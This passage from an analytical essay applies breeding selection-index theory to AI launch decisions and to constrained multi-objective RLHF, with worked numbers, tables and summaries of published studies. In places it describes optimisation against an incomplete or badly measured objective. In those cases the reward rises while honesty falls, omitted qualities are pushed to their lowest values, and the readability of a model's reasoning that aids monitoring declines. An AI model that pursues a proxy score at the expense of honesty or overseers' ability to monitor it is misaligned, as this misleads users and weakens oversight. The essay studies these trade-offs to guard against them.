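Choosing the gains that look fairest can reduce the total gain. If the panel asked for equal improvement in all three qualities, it would get only 0.34 of each, or 1.02 in total, compared with 1.35 under equal economic weights. To equalize the gains, the desired-gains index has to counteract the negative correlation between preference and honesty, and it does so by putting heavy weight on the noisiest test.

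### The price hidden in a constraint

Gibson and Kennedy (1990) made the main objection to both methods in *The use of constrained selection indexes in breeding for economic merit*. They showed that every constrained index has implied economic weights, which are the weights that would lead an ordinary index to the same choice. If the breeder knows the true weights and merit is linear, the ordinary index is by definition the best possible, so a constraint usually lowers total merit. They found published examples where the loss could be severe, and concluded that breeders selecting for economic merit should avoid constrained indexes.

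The restricted index implies a weight of 0.81 on honesty, which a panel might well accept. The desired-gains index with d = (1, 1, 0) is harder to defend because its implied weights are in the ratio 1 : 2.8 : 2.2. A panel that asked only for capability and preference to rise together would in effect be valuing preference almost three times as much as capability.

The implied weights can even have the wrong sign. *Constrained Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices*, a guide to the breeding software package selection.index, works through an example with synthetic maize data. The breeder asks for 5 more units of yield, 2 fewer of plant height and 1 more day to maturity. The index produces gains in those proportions, but the implied weight is slightly negative for yield and positive for height. A breeder who wanted high yields and short plants would therefore have selected as if yield were slightly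 undesirable and height desirable.

Gibson and Kennedy argued that breeders can always estimate economic weights and can test how much the result depends on uncertain ones. That is reasonable for milk or feed, but honesty has no market price, and a weight based on lost revenue would miss falsehoods that users never discover. The panel may find it easier to decide on an outcome for such a trait ("honesty must not fall") than to estimate its economic weight.

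This reply justifies using a constraint. But a panel that sets one on honesty should still calculate and disclose the implied weight and the loss in other qualities, because either could show that the panel has asked for something it doesn't want. A panel that sets economic weights should instead check the predicted changes, as USDA does in its forecast for cow fertility.

Gibson and Kennedy's objection is strongest when the quality of a test changes. The weight implied by a restriction can double when the developer measures honesty badly, even though honesty is no more valuable.

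### When the honesty test gets worse

Suppose the candidates stay the same but the noise variance of the honesty score rises from 1 to 9, which reduces its reliability from 0.5 to 0.1. With equal economic weights, honesty now falls by 0.12 per unit of intensity, because the noisy score's coefficient in the index is only 0.07. The weight needed to keep honesty constant rises to 1.54, and the loss rises to 16%.

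| Reliability of the honesty test | Change in honesty at equal weights | Weight that holds honesty level | Loss of capability and preference from holding it level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.34 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 0.5 | +0.08 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 0.1 | −0.12 | 1.54 | 16% |
| No test | −0.17 | 1.98 | 21% |

In the last row, the developer has no honesty score, but it can still protect honesty if it knows from earlier candidates that preference and honesty are negatively correlated. It does this by ignoring preference and choosing on capability alone. An unreliable honesty test leads to much the same policy. As the test's reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the preference coefficient in the restricted index drops from 70% to 24% of the capability coefficient. The developer gives up candidates that users like because it can't tell which of them are also honest.

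A better test therefore makes honesty easier to protect, but only if the developer also values honesty. With a perfect test and an economic weight of zero on honesty, the index uses the honesty score only as evidence about the other two qualities, and honesty falls by 0.34. With a weight of 1 and no test, it falls by 0.17. With both the weight and the perfect test, it rises by 0.34.

The minimum, which requires measured honesty to be at least average, has the same weakness. With a reliability of 0.5, a quarter of the candidates that pass are actually below average in honesty. With a reliability of 0.1, the share is 40%, and if the developer launches the most capable and popular candidate that passes, its honesty will on average be about 0.05 below the mean for all candidates.

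### Errors in the weights and the tables

Moderate errors in the economic weights have little effect on total merit, so breeders who care only about the total can tolerate rough weights. If all three qualities are worth the same but the developer gives honesty half the correct weight, total merit falls by 4%. If the developer gives honesty twice the correct weight, total merit falls by 11%.

Honesty is much more sensitive to the weight than the total is. It changes by −0.13 at half the correct weight, +0.08 at the correct weight and +0.41 at twice the correct weight. A panel that tested its weights only by their effect on the total could conclude that the exact weight hardly matters, even though the weight determines whether honesty rises or falls. The sensitivity analysis that Gibson and Kennedy recommend should therefore report the change in each quality separately.

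A restriction avoids errors in the stated weight on honesty, but it depends on G being right. The table shows how honesty changes when the developer uses a restricted index built on one wrong number.

| Quantity | Developer's estimate | True value | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of preference and honesty | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.10 |
| Correlation of capability and honesty | 0 | −0.2 | −0.14 |
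| Reliability of the honesty test | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.10 |

An error of 0.2 would be quite ordinary even after twenty launches with five candidates each. Correcting for noise means dividing the correlation between the two scores by √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63, which raises its standard error from 0.11 to about 0.17. The error in the second row does the most damage because capability has the largest coefficient.

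The situation in the third row could arise if every run of the honesty test used the same biased grader, which would make the test look more reliable than it is. The developer would then need a smaller honesty coefficient to satisfy the restriction in its calculations.

A panel can guard against such errors by aiming for a small predicted gain in honesty instead of zero change. With the original numbers, an economic weight of about 1.1 gives a predicted gain of 0.12 per unit of intensity, enough to offset the error in the first or third row. The gain in capability and preference drops from 1.35 to about 1.24.

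### Qualities outside the score

The response formula also predicts changes in qualities outside the launch score. Course notes from the Armidale Animal Breeding Summer Course (2006) calculate the change in a trait per index point as the slope of a regression of the trait on the index. If the errors in the outside test are unrelated to the errors in the launch scores, the developer can estimate this slope by testing archived candidates for the new quality and fitting a line to the results against their index scores. This doesn't require estimating the whole of G.

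Take the readability of a model's written reasoning, which helps people monitor it. Suppose its true standard deviation is 1, and it has a correlation of −0.3 with capability, 0 with preference and 0.2 with honesty. The restricted index then lowers readability by

(−0.3 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.31) / 1.35 = −0.15

per unit of intensity, or 0.23 for the best of ten. The restriction protects honesty and nothing else. A developer who ignored honesty altogether would lose only slightly more readability, 0.17.

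Such predictions are less certain than predictions for the traits under direct selection. In a thesis on selection for body weight and egg production, Astuti found that the formulas predicted correlated responses less accurately than direct ones, and that the correlated predictions were less accurate when heritabilities were high and the negative genetic correlation was strong than when both were low. This is unfortunate for a launch panel, which most needs a warning when an unfavourable correlation is strong. The forecasts are best used to decide which qualities to test on the chosen candidate before launch.

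### What happens to omitted qualities in the long run

Selection index theory predicts that an omitted quality will rise, fall or stay the same depending on its covariance with the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a much bleaker result for an AI system that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete objective.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can give the system an objective that covers only some. The person wants more of every attribute, but limited resources make it impossible to raise all of them forever. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower a missing attribute, use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

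They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, optimises only revenue and engagement, and can't push any value below zero. (The starting values and the floor are invented.) Utility begins at 16 and can reach 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls toward 14.1 as revenue and engagement approach 7.07 and the other two approach zero. A designer who checked only the early results would see the incomplete objective working well.

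The loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition holds, for instance, when total benefit and total resource use are each sums of separate contributions from the attributes, and increasing any attribute brings less and less benefit relative to the resources it uses.

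Choosing the best of ten candidates is far from this limit. The developer moves only 1.54 standard deviations along the index, and there may be room to improve an omitted quality at the same time. If that quality has no covariance with the index, its expected change is zero. The theorem is more relevant to long training on a fixed reward, or to many launches on the same score when each model passes its changes on to the next. There, the losses from a small unfavourable covariance can accumulate, and a neutral covariance can become unfavourable as the easy improvements run out and qualities begin to compete for the same resources.

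Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, one of which is to hold constant every attribute the objective leaves out, as a restricted index does for the traits it names. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown. A restricted index has the same problem, because a developer can restrict only the traits it has thought of and measured.

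The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. At each step, the person includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state in the model. A launch panel could apply the same idea by recalculating the weights before every launch and adding any quality that has started to fall. Reusing last year's score would be closer to keeping the objective fixed.

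### Constraints during training

AI researchers apply the same idea when they train models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the AI model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the judgements into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. It then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit d, by training on

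reward − λ × (cost − d)

During training, the multiplier λ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. Over three rounds of training, adjusting λ this way balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weighting did.

The multiplier, λ, is an implied economic weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the training score as one sum, in which ordinary objectives have chosen weights and constrained objectives have multipliers. A developer who records λ at the end of training therefore knows the weight the safety limit implied and can consider whether it was reasonable.

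Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a close counterpart of the breeders' response formula. For a small training step of size η, the change in the average reward for objective m is approximately

η × covariance of reward m with the total score

The covariance is across the answers a model might give to the same prompt. If the total reward is a weighted sum, an objective's covariance with it is the weighted sum of that objective's covariances with each reward. With the values of G from the launch example and weights of 1 on capability and preference, a weight of 0.5 on honesty keeps honesty level, as it does at launch when the developer has a perfect test. The formula has no separate noise term because it predicts the change in the reward itself. If the reward measures honesty badly, the reward can rise while honesty falls.

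Lu and Jiang tested nine established ways of combining objectives, including fixed weights and Lagrangian constraints like those in Safe RLHF. They trained small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, eight of the nine methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, seven of the nine improved all three, and only fixed weights caused a conflict between objectives. As in the experiments that trained models to win over an audience, a covariance measured on one model poorly predicted the covariance on another.

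The covariances also change as the model learns, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later under the same weights. Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, responds by raising an objective's weight only when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. Like the one-sided restriction that a launch panel needs, it leaves the weights alone while every objective is improving. COVER only partly solved the problem, since accuracy still fell 10.1 percentage points from its peak, compared with 14.9 under fixed weights, and ended at 43.5% instead of 35.8%.

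Other recent methods also replace weights that developers set by hand. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says that fixed manual weights are common in training large models, and instead gives each desired behaviour its own threshold and adjustable multiplier. *RVPO* (2026) penalises uneven scores to keep training from neglecting individual criteria when it averages many rewards. A very high score on one criterion therefore makes up less for a low score on another. With up to 17 criteria, RVPO achieved better average results on a health benchmark than a method that standardises each reward and adds them up. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model is writing an answer and doesn't change the model's parameters. Like a prompt patch, it wouldn't carry over to a later model fine-tuned from those parameters.

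All these methods depend on the quality of the safety score. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model from Safe RLHF reacted to keywords. It gave a harmful rating of 0.80 to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the answer mentioned lock-picking. They trace another fault to learning from comparisons. Five answers produce ten pairwise comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless answer can then receive an unsafe score because it was compared with an even safer one.

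Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model on safe and unsafe labels and replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. People preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons. The researchers prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. With a maximum reward of 10 and an ε of 0.1, this guarantee requires a penalty of at least 100. They used a moderate penalty, so the theorem gives no tight bound for the models they trained. Like the restricted index, the method controls only an average, so individual answers can still be harmful.

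A more cautious approach allows for uncertainty in the measurement. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then test it on prompts they have held back. The model passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit:

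average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers)

The value of t depends on how much confidence the developer wants. With a standard deviation of 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.34 for 25 answers and 0.08 for 400. A noisier or smaller test makes the requirement stricter. If no model passes, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model.

Chittepu and colleagues tried this on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The method produced safe models with high probability and improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods. "Safe" here means safe according to the cost model, so the guarantee covers sampling error but not a cost model that scores answers wrongly or leaves out a type of harm.
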